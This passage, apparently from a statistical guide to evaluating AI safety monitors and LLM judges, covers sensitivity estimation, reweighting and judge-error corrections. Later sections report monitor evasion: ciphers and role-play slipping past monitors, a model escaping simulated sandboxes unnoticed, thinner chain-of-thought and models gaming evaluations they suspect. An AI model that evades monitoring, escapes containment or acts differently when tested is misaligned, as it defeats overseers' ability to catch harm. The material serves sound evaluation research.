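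Every case belongs to several groups, so a table by style and a table by source model may show the same weakness twice. Splitting the cases by every combination of groups would leave most cells nearly empty.

Logistic regression estimates the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. The evaluator fits it to the harmful cases only, with the monitor's verdict as the outcome. The result might be

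log-odds of a flag = 3.0 − 2.0 × (indirect wording) − 1.0 × (story),

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A log-odds of *x* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Sensitivity is therefore 95% with neither feature, 88% for stories, 73% for indirect wording and 50% for both together. If the monitor in fact catches far fewer than half of the indirect stories, the model needs another term that applies only when both features are present.

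A second model, fitted to the harmless cases, shows how the same features affect false alarms. As Usher-Smith and colleagues note, logistic models let researchers study separately what affects sensitivity and what affects specificity. A single model fitted to all the verdicts without the labels would mix sensitivity and specificity with prevalence, the share of cases that are harmful. If stories in the test set were harmful more often than lists, the monitor would seem stricter with stories even if its error rates were the same for both.

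Regression cannot separate style from source if every story comes from the same model. If the monitor catches every case with some feature, the ordinary estimate for that feature becomes infinite, and the evaluator must use a version of the regression that limits extreme estimates. Precision depends more on the number of misses than on the number of cases. A common rule of thumb calls for ten misses per feature, so 22 misses among 300 harmful cases could support a regression with about two features.

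### Likelihood ratios and the reader of a single flag

In 2003, Goehring, Perrier and Morabia argued in *Spectrum bias*, a paper in *Statistics in Medicine*, that differences between groups often don't matter for decisions. A doctor with a test result in hand wants to know how far it should change the odds of disease. Two likelihood ratios give the answer:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

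negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Multiplying the odds before a test by the likelihood ratio for its result gives the odds after it. Goehring and colleagues observed that sensitivity and specificity usually move in opposite directions from one group to another, so likelihood ratios change less than either. They proposed dividing a group's likelihood ratio by the overall one and calling the test biased only if the result differs from 1. Two of the three medical examples they discuss in detail showed bias. The third, exercise testing for heart disease, showed none between groups defined by age, sex or other illnesses.

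The results that Eiras and colleagues reported for HarmBench's classifier, on original outputs and on the same outputs rewritten as stories, fit this argument:

| | Original outputs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88% | 64% |
| False-positive rate | 22% | 14% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Chance of harm if flagged, at 20% prevalence | 50% | 53% |
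| Chance of harm if not flagged, at 20% prevalence | 4% | 9% |

The objection holds for a reviewer deciding how much attention to give a flagged output. About half of the flags are correct in each style, so the reviewer can treat the two styles alike. The ratios are imprecise because the test was small, but nothing suggests that a flag on a story deserves less attention.

It fails for anyone who needs to know how much harm gets through. Out of 1,000 harmful outputs, the classifier would miss 120 in the original style and 360 as stories. An output that it leaves unflagged is also more than twice as likely to be harmful if it is a story. This follows from the algebra, because the two ratios together determine sensitivity:

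sensitivity = *LR*₊ × (1 − *LR*₋) / (*LR*₊ − *LR*₋)

If two groups differ in sensitivity, they must also differ in at least one likelihood ratio. Here they differ mainly in the negative likelihood ratio.

Even the positive ratio changes when sensitivity and specificity don't move together. In UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, Newman and Kohn explain that a change in the severity of disease affects only sensitivity, while a change in the mix of healthy people affects only specificity. Attacks on AI models usually resemble the first case, since attackers change the harmful requests but not the ordinary traffic. Karne's figures for Llama Guard 3, at a false-positive rate of 1%, give a positive ratio of about 94 if all the harmful requests are blunt and 15 if all are indirect. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a flagged request has a 49% chance of being harmful when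 the attacks are blunt and 13% when they are indirect, which could change whether a company blocks it automatically.

Likelihood ratios also vary widely in medical research. In one study that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, the positive likelihood ratio of an exercise test for heart disease was 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower blood pressure. Goehring and colleagues had found no bias for the same kind of test when patients were grouped differently, so a ratio that is stable across one set of groups may still vary across another. In the first simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, the likelihood ratios changed tenfold as prevalence varied, far more than sensitivity or specificity did.

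## How to estimate sensitivity for the cases expected in use

Once evaluators know a monitor's sensitivity in each group, they can estimate its sensitivity on a different mix of cases. They multiply each group's sensitivity by the share of harmful cases the group is expected to make up in use, then add the results. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. Overall sensitivity on the test set is the same weighted average, calculated with the test set's shares.

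Suppose the test set in the earlier example of plain requests, role-play and ciphers contained 500 harmful cases:

| Group | Caught in the test | Sensitivity | Share in the test set | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 392 of 400 | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Role-play | 60 of 75 | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Cipher | 8 of 25 | 32% | 5% | 40% |
| **Overall sensitivity (95% interval)** | | | **92.0% (90.0–94.0%)** | **66.2% (58.4–74.0%)** |

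The intervals come from the variance of the weighted average,

variance = *w*₁²*Se*₁(1 − *Se*₁)/*n*₁ + *w*₂²*Se*₂(1 − *Se*₂)/*n*₂ + …,

where *n*ₖ is the number of harmful test cases in group *k*. The standard error is the square root of this, 1.0 points for the test set's mix and 4.0 points for the mix in use. The second interval is almost four times as wide because the group with the largest weight has the fewest cases. Those 25 cipher cases account for 88% of the variance.

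Specificity needs its own weights, taken from the expected mix of harmless cases. AUROC is harder to standardise because it also compares harmful cases from one group with harmless cases from another, so averaging the groups' AUROCs gives the wrong answer. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) gives formulas for both, and its AUROC formula weights pairs of cases.

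### Which groups need more test cases

An evaluator who knows the expected mix before collecting cases can get a much more precise estimate from the same number. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of cases. Each group should get a number proportional to

*w*ₖ × √(*Se*ₖ(1 − *Se*ₖ)),

so a group needs more cases if it has a large weight or if its verdicts vary a lot. Verdicts vary most when sensitivity is near 50%. These are the standard errors for four ways to divide 500 cases:

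| Division | Plain / role-play / cipher | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original test set | 400 / 75 / 25 | 4.0 points |
| Equal numbers | 167 / 167 / 166 | 1.8 points |
| In proportion to the shares in use | 150 / 150 / 200 | 1.7 points |
| Neyman's rule | 60 / 172 / 268 | 1.6 points |

Reducing the standard error to 1.6 points with the original proportions would take about 3,300 cases. But most of the improvement comes from no longer using 400 cases for plain requests, and testing equal numbers of each type does almost as well as Neyman's rule. Equal numbers also suit an evaluator who is unsure what mix of cases to expect in use.

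Neyman's rule requires the sensitivities that the test is supposed to measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, suggests running a small pilot to estimate how much results vary, then using those estimates in a main round. But a pilot that is too small can mislead. If the monitor's true sensitivity to role-play is 80%, it has an 11% chance of catching all ten role-play cases in a pilot. The estimated variation would then be zero, so the rule would assign no further cases to role-play, and the final estimate would be calculated with a role-play sensitivity of 100%. That error alone would make the overall figure 6 points too high.

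*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) chooses cases one at a time. Before each choice, it draws a plausible value for the variation in each group, using a wide range of values for groups with few cases. In a test on online comments, its mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than when every group had the same number of cases. Simpler methods that relied on a small pilot sample could do more than ten times worse than the ideal.

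Evaluators can also predict the variation from automatic scores, but the benefit is inconsistent. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Neyman's rule gave large improvements on some tasks and did worse than the baseline on others. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that mean squared error fell by 3% or 7% on one dataset, depending on which judge supplied the scores. Sampling equal numbers from each group, with a sensible minimum, is a safe default.

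### Shares of harm and shares of traffic

The weights are shares of the harmful cases, which can be very different from shares of all traffic. An invented million requests could produce the mix in the example:

| Group | Requests | Harmful requests | Share of traffic | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 899,000 | 300 | 89.9% | 30% |
| Role-play | 100,000 | 300 | 10.0% | 30% |
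| Cipher | 1,000 | 400 | 0.1% | 40% |

Weighting each group by its share of traffic would put sensitivity at 96%, because ciphers would get almost no weight. Software can often sort requests into groups with little effort, but finding each group's share of all harmful requests also requires an estimate of how often requests in each group are harmful.

That estimate adds its own error. If people work out the shares from a random sample of *m* harmful cases in use, the extra variance is approximately

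[*w*₁(*Se*₁ − *Se*)² + *w*₂(*Se*₂ − *Se*)² + …] / *m*.

With 100 such cases, this adds a standard error of 2.9 points. Combining it with the 1.6 points from the best division of test cases gives a total of 3.3 points. The evaluator could instead ignore the test set and measure sensitivity directly on those 100 cases. That raises the standard error to 4.7 points, but it doesn't assume that the monitor does as well in use as in testing. Either way, if one request in a thousand is harmful, the evaluator would have to label a simple random sample of about 100,000 requests to find 100 harmful ones.

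#### How medicine transports accuracy

Medical statisticians call the general problem transportability. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) describes the usual approach to diagnostic tests as "transportation by accuracy", which assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population and only the prevalence changes. The spectrum effect is a reason to doubt this. Standardisation makes the weaker assumption that sensitivity stays the same within each group.

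For that to be plausible, the groups have to capture every characteristic that affects the monitor's accuracy. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) call such characteristics prediction error modifiers in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. A characteristic biases the estimate only if it affects accuracy and its frequency differs between testing and use. The explicitness of a request probably meets both conditions, since it made a large difference to the accuracy of the monitors Karne tested, and benchmarks often contain blunt requests.

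When there are too many characteristics for a table of groups, evaluators can weight each case separately. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, give the formula

sensitivity in use = sum of *v* over flagged harmful test cases / sum of *v* over all harmful test cases,

where *v* is the odds that a case with those characteristics comes from use rather than from the test set. A statistical model that learns to tell the two sources apart can supply these odds. The method needs no labels from the new population, but it assumes that cases with the same characteristics are harmful equally often in both places. A benchmark designed to be half harmful will usually break this assumption. The evaluator then needs some labelled harmful cases from use to estimate the weights.

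Steingrimsson and colleagues applied their methods to a model that predicts who will get lung cancer within six years. In data from two screening trials, its sensitivity was 61% and its specificity 67%. They then estimated its accuracy for everyone in the US who met one trial's entry criteria, using the characteristics of 219 people from a national health survey. The estimated sensitivity was higher, at about 84%, and the specificity was lower, at 41%, while AUROC stayed near 0.70. The people in the survey had smoked for longer and were more often ill, so more of them probably scored above the fixed threshold.

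A change of population can therefore raise sensitivity as well as lower it. But the researchers had no cancer diagnoses from the survey to check these estimates against. People who volunteer for trials are often healthier than others who qualify, so the two populations could differ in ways the recorded characteristics don't capture.

### Weights from confirmed catches

Companies already have some information about harm in use from flagged cases that reviewers have confirmed as harmful, but these over-represent the types of case the monitor catches well. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 600 plain requests, 300 role-plays and 100 ciphers. Weighting the monitor's sensitivity to each type by its share of these cases gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.6 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 32%, or 86%.

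A better estimate first divides each count by the group's sensitivity:

| Group | Confirmed catches | Sensitivity | Estimated harmful cases | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 600 | 98% | 612 | 47% |
| Role-play | 300 | 80% | 375 | 29% |
| Cipher | 100 | 32% | 313 | 24% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **1,300** | |

The monitor caught 1,000 of about 1,300 harmful cases, so its sensitivity is 77%. Cipher cases make up 24% of the harmful cases but 10% of those the monitor caught.

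The correction is unreliable where sensitivity is low. The 32% estimate comes from 8 catches in 25 test cases, and its 95% interval runs from 17% to 52%. At 17%, the 100 cipher catches would represent about 580 harmful cases, and overall sensitivity would be 64%. At 52%, they would represent about 190 cases, and overall sensitivity would be 85%. Testing more cipher cases would narrow this range, but collecting more catches from use would not.

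No correction can produce an estimate for a group that the monitor never catches. If the traffic also contained 500 harmful requests of a kind that the monitor always misses, the monitor's sensitivity would be 56%, but the catches would be the same. Many harmful requests can also go undetected when sensitivity to a group is low but above zero. A monitor that catches 2% of a group would miss 150 cases in a row about 5% of the time.

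The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations. It checked the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, but still treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. To find a group of cases that the monitor never catches, a company needs a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as user complaints, outside reports or a random sample of unflagged outputs.

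### Uncertain mixes and attackers who choose

Any mix of the three groups gives an overall sensitivity between 32% and 98%, the figures for the worst and best groups. Even rough knowledge of the mix narrows this range. If ciphers make up between 20% and 60% of the harm and the other two groups share the rest equally, overall sensitivity is between 55% and 78%. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing one mix and giving a narrow interval around it.

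An attacker who can see which requests get through will move towards the group where the monitor is weakest. If a share ε of the harm comes from such attackers and the rest follows the expected mix, then

sensitivity = (1 − ε) × sensitivity on the expected mix + ε × sensitivity in the worst group.

In the example, sensitivity falls from 66% to 59% if a fifth of the harm comes from attackers who adapt, and to 49% if half does.

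The group with the lowest sensitivity is not always the attacker's best choice, because the attack also has to get useful help from the protected model. Suppose 10% of cipher requests get a usable answer, compared with 60% of role-plays. If the monitor catches usable and unusable answers at the same rate within each group, 6.8% of cipher requests and 12% of role-plays get usable help without a flag. Role-play is the better attack in this case, even though the monitor catches 80% of role-plays and only 32% of cipher requests.

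Reporting the worst group's sensitivity suits a monitor that guards against severe harm from determined people, where a single miss could be disastrous. An average over plausible mixes of cases is more useful for estimating total harm from a large population of users, most of whom know nothing about the monitor. Describing a customer-service chatbot's monitor only by its performance on ciphers that users never send would be misleading.

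The worst figure also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the cases. If the monitor catches 54% of cases that use one cipher and 10% of those that use another, and each cipher makes up half of the cipher cases, splitting them by cipher lowers the worst figure from 32% to 10%. This is another reason to fix the groups in advance. Evaluators should publish the worst figure next to the average and the range of mixes, with the number of cases used for each.

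### When test results do not carry over

Standardisation assumes that a monitor's sensitivity within each group is the same in testing and in use. Checking this requires labelled harmful cases from use. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) deals with a similar untestable assumption. It changes how likely an outcome is for people with given characteristics, so that the assumption is violated by varying amounts, and measures how much the result changes.

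The same idea works for group sensitivities. If the odds of a catch in every group are half as high in use as in testing, the three sensitivities fall to 96%, 67% and 19%, and the overall figure falls from 66% to 56%. If the odds are a quarter as high, the overall figure falls to 47%. A factor of four is not extreme, since by Karne's figures, WildGuard's odds of catching an indirectly worded request differed by a factor of 3.8 between two benchmarks.

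#### New and stronger attacks

Reweighting can't help with an attack that the test set doesn't contain. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues formally require that every kind of case that occurs in the target population have some chance of appearing in the test data. If a new attack makes up 10% of the harm and nobody knows how well the monitor detects it, overall sensitivity in the example could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, before allowing for sampling error.

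A known attack can also get stronger. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Davies (2026) found that a monitor OpenAI had once used in production missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of attacks from a single method, depending on how much the attacks had been optimised. A monitor's sensitivity to one attack family is therefore a range, and evaluators should record how much effort went into each attack. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) explains that developers have no real examples of harmful agent activity before they release a system, so they test monitors on synthetic ones. Showing that these resemble real misconduct is an unsolved problem.

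#### A changed source model

Monitors for AI agents often read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. A new model may write down less of its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Sensitivity measured on an older model's transcripts may therefore overestimate the monitor's sensitivity on GPT-6 Astra's, even if the kinds of misbehaviour are the same.

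AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

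AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, restricted environments for running AI agents, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

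The 45% counts attempts that both succeeded and went unnoticed, so it is not a miss rate. A model that is better at escaping would raise it even if the monitor caught the same share of escapes. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so its sensitivity depended on the kind of escape. Grouping all of these as "sandbox escapes" would hide this difference, and the monitor's overall sensitivity for the group would change with any model that preferred simpler routes.

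Evaluators should therefore repeat the test when the source model changes. Researchers in other fields also tend to neglect changes over time. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* reviewed 90 publications from 2021 and found that 33 examined whether a model's performance carried over to another site, but only 18 examined whether it carried over to another time.

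#### Models that suspect a test

Some models notice signs that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, calls it evaluation gaming when a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour in response. The 96% figure does not show how often Claude Mythos 5.2 did this, because a model can consider whether it is being evaluated without changing its behaviour.

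Evaluation gaming could bias measured sensitivity in either direction. If a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test, the harmful cases that evaluators collect may come from its least cautious runs, and the monitor will look better than it is. But a model may reveal less when it infers that it is being monitored. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. If a model infers monitoring more often in tests than in use, a monitor that reads its reasoning could do better in use than the test suggests.

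An evaluator can also group runs by whether the model says it suspects a test, then compare the monitor's sensitivity between the two groups. If the model voices suspicion in 96% of runs, only about 40 of 1,000 runs would be free of it, and few of those might contain any harm. A model can also suspect a test without saying so. The experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether staged scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide any meaningful evidence.

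Harmful cases from actual use are the most direct check, if someone found them without the monitor's help. Even a few can reveal a large change in sensitivity. If users reported ten harmful cipher requests, a monitor with a true sensitivity of 32% would miss all ten only 2% of the time. Users may report unusual cases, so ten misses could reflect how the cases were found, but they would justify labelling a random sample of cipher requests before relying on the test figure again.

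## How to correct a count of harmful outputs for the judge's errors

Evaluators often use a judge to estimate how much harm a model produces. The share of outputs the judge flags is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Multiplying it by the judge's precision, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, removes only the false alarms. An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for both errors.

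### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Suppose a share θ of outputs is harmful. The judge flags a fraction *Se* of these and a fraction 1 − *Sp* of the rest, so

flagged rate = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ) = *J* × θ + (1 − *Sp*),

where *J* is Youden's J. Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + *Sp* − 1) / *J*.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. If a judge flags 10% of outputs, the estimates are:

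| Sensitivity | Specificity | *J* | Estimated share of harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 95% | 0.87 | 5.7% |
| 66.2% | 95% | 0.61 | 8.2% |
| 92% | 92% | 0.84 | 2.4% |

The two sensitivities are those of the monitor in the earlier cipher example, one measured on its test set and the other in use. An evaluator who relied on the test-set figure would estimate a rate of 5.7% when the true rate was 8.2%, missing 30% of the harmful outputs.

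Losing three points of specificity changes the estimate more than losing 26 points of sensitivity. An error of one percentage point in sensitivity moves the estimate by about θ/*J* points, while the same error in specificity moves it by about (1 − θ)/*J* points. When 5.7% of outputs are harmful, the error in specificity matters 16 times as much. In a medical example from *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of the actions were faulty, so the raw count of warnings could be up to four times the true number of faulty actions.

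The formula gives a negative estimate when the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate. For example, if a judge with a specificity of 95% flags 4% of outputs, the estimate is −1.1%. Researchers usually replace such values with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers were similar, and set the estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%. An estimate of zero then means that the judge flagged no more outputs than would be expected from false positives alone.

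### How precise the corrected rate is

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adapted the Rogan-Gladen estimator to language-model judges and gives its approximate variance:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *p* is the flagged share of *n* outputs, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful cases that people labelled to measure the judge's errors. Suppose the judge flags 10% of 10,000 outputs, and its sensitivity was measured as 92% on 100 harmful cases and its specificity as 95% on 100 harmless ones. The corrected rate is 5.7%, with a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from about 1% to 10%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 97% of the variance. The paper's rule for dividing the 200 labels would assign about 175 to harmless cases and 25 to harmful ones, which would lower the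 standard error to 1.9 points.

The evaluator could also have people label 200 random outputs and count the harmful ones, without using the judge. The standard error would be 1.6 points, which is smaller than with either division. The paper works out when a corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed 85% even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are harmful. By the same formula, they have to exceed about 95% when 5.7% of outputs are harmful and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges the researchers tested on human preferences between chatbots met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

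A high *J* also does not guarantee a precise count. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend comparing models with the judge that has the highest *J*, because the raw difference between two models' rates is *J* times the true difference. They compare two judges on 1,000 cases, of which 8.3% are safety violations. Judge A has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85% (*J* = 0.61), while judge B has 57% and 92% (*J* = 0.49). But judge A flags 19.6% of the cases and judge B 11.6%, and judge A's extra false alarms add noise. Even if both judges' error rates were known exactly, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points with either judge. If violations were much rarer, judge B would give a slightly more precise rate.

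### What the correction assumes

The labelled cases can contain a different share of harmful outputs from the traffic being measured. For example, an evaluator can measure a judge's error rates on a set that is half harmful and use them to correct a count from traffic that is 1% harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that, with enough labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimator remains unbiased when the share of harm differs, while several alternatives do not.

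Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, confirmed this with human preferences between chatbot answers. They varied the share of positive cases in the labelled set from 30% to 70% while keeping it at about 51% in the test set. The Rogan-Gladen estimator's mean bias stayed below 0.007. Their own method, which converts a judge's scores into expected labels, was wrong by up to 0.14 in either direction. But when both sets had the same share of positive cases, its intervals were nine times narrower than the Rogan-Gladen estimator's.

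The result assumes that, among cases with the same true label, the judge flags the same share in the labelled set as in the outputs of interest. This holds if the judge's verdict depends only on the true label. Under a spectrum effect, the verdict also depends on something else, such as the wording, style or source model. Landesberg and Narayan changed the number of positive cases in the labelled set but not the kinds, so their test does not show that the correction still works under a spectrum effect.

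*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the condition fails. Attacks succeed half the time against each of two AI systems, and a judge is right about 80% of the outputs from both, but it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. If an evaluator corrects both success rates using the judge's errors on the first system, the results are 50% and 73%, which widens a false gap of 14 points to 23. *J* is 0.60 on both systems, so comparing *J* alone would not have revealed the problem.

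The size of the error follows from a formula that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives. If an evaluator corrects model A's rate with the judge's error rates on model B, then, with enough labels,

error = [θ × (*Se*_A − *Se*_B) − (1 − θ) × (*Sp*_A − *Sp*_B)] / *J*_B,

where θ is the true rate for model A. Suppose 10% of model A's outputs are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 95% on model B. If its sensitivity on model A is only 66.2%, the estimate will be 3.0 points too low. If instead its specificity on model A is 92%, the estimate will be 3.1 points too high. When harm is rare, a small difference in false alarms between models can do as much damage as a large difference in misses.

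Such differences do occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones but rarely made this mistake with other models. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Two judges scored the same clinical responses, and GPT-5.4-nano labeled more of them unsafe than Claude Sonnet 5 did, by 54 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5 for Grok 4.3. The paper concludes that how much GPT-5.4-nano overcounts depends on which model wrote the responses. But if Gemini's responses were mostly safe and Grok's mostly unsafe, a judge with constant error rates could produce the same pattern, because only safe responses can cause false alarms. Human labels for both models' responses would show whether the judge's error rates differ.

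### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. In the version called PPI++, people label a random sample of one model's outputs, and the judge scores both the sample and the rest. The estimate is

harmful share of the sample + λ × (flagged share of the rest − flagged share of the sample).

The second term adjusts for chance differences between the labelled sample and the other outputs. Suppose 14 of 200 labelled outputs are harmful (7%) and the judge flags 24 of the 200 (12%). If it flags only 10% of the 10,000 other outputs, the sample probably contains a larger share of harmful outputs than the rest. The weight λ determines how far to adjust. When the sample is a small part of the total, the best λ is close to the harmful share of flagged outputs minus the harmful share of unflagged ones. If 13 of the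 24 flagged outputs and 1 of the 176 unflagged ones are harmful, λ is about 0.54, and the estimate is 7% − 0.54 × (12% − 10%), or 5.9%.

Applying the Rogan-Gladen estimator to the same labels is equivalent to using this formula with a λ of 1/*J*, which is 1.15 here and gives an estimate of 4.7%. The two methods differ more as the judge gets worse. As *J* approaches zero, the best λ also approaches zero, so PPI++ relies on the human labels alone. With Rogan-Gladen, λ grows without limit and magnifies every error.

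For a judge with 92% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true rate of 5.7% and human labels on 200 randomly chosen outputs, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, 1.6 with the human labels alone and 1.2 with PPI++. PPI++ with 200 labels is therefore about as precise as 360 human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance any standard estimator can achieve in large samples.

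Another test used human preferences between chatbots, with 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons labelled. PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen estimator. But with so few labels, the labelled preferences alone would have given intervals at least as narrow as those of PPI++. The judges had *J* values between 0.14 and 0.46, too low to add much information.

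PPI++ doesn't need to assume that the verdict depends only on the true label, because the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs in question. They contain the same mix of styles and topics, so the judge makes the same kinds of errors on them. Each source model therefore needs its own labels. If the labelled outputs came from another model, the first term would measure that model's rate of harm. Fiedler shows that the only λ that removes this error is 1/*J*, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator, with all its assumptions.

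### A test with two source models

Fiedler tested whether a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The study concerns correct answers rather than harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same.

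Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for measuring the judge's errors. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as a company might if it had labels for its current model and none for a new one. The separate correction used labels for both models, which doubled the cost. PPI++ also used labels for both, but on half as many questions, so it cost the same as the shared correction. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Each difference is Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

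| Subject | *J* for Gemma, Qwen | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09, 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Maths | 0.40, 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Law | 0.14, 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
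| Engineering | 0.34, 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma looked worse although it was better. The shared correction made this mistake larger. When two models share the same error rates, the term 1 − *Sp* cancels in the subtraction, and

corrected difference = raw difference / *J*.

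Dividing by Qwen's *J* of 0.38 turns a raw difference of −12.7 points into about −33. As long as *J* is positive, a shared correction makes the gap look larger but cannot change which model looks better. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern in biology even though it belongs to Gemma 3's family. The shared correction gave a difference of −21.8 points, while PPI++ gave +13.7.

In biology, the PPI++ estimate had the right sign but was three times the true difference, and its interval excluded the true value. This may be bad luck, because with such a low *J*, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, which all came from one random third of the questions. Doubling the number of labels from the same third hardly changed the estimate (+14.2).

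In the maths result, the shared correction confidently favoured the wrong model. An evaluator who compared only *J* beforehand might have concluded that sharing was safe, because the difference between the models was −0.12, with an interval (−0.25 to +0.02) that included zero. But the judge's sensitivity was 89% for Gemma and 95% for Qwen, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore a better check than comparing *J* alone.

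Raw verdicts can also give the right difference between two models by accident. On law questions, the judge accepted 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct. The two errors were nearly equal, so the raw difference was close to the true one.

### Shared, separate or group-by-group correction

The safest methods need the most labels. With four source models and 200 labels per set, a shared correction takes 200 labels. A separate correction for each model takes 800, as does PPI++. Measuring the judge's errors in three groups of outputs from each model takes 2,400. Labelling outputs from every model also accounts for a judge that is lenient towards its own model family.

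A shared correction saves less labelling than this suggests, because checking that the judge has the same error rates on every model requires labels from every model. Fiedler suggests doing this check first and, if the error rates prove stable, reusing them in later evaluations of the same models. An evaluator who can label a random sample from each model should normally use PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen estimator is more useful when the labelled cases are not a random sample, for example because someone collected extra harmful ones.

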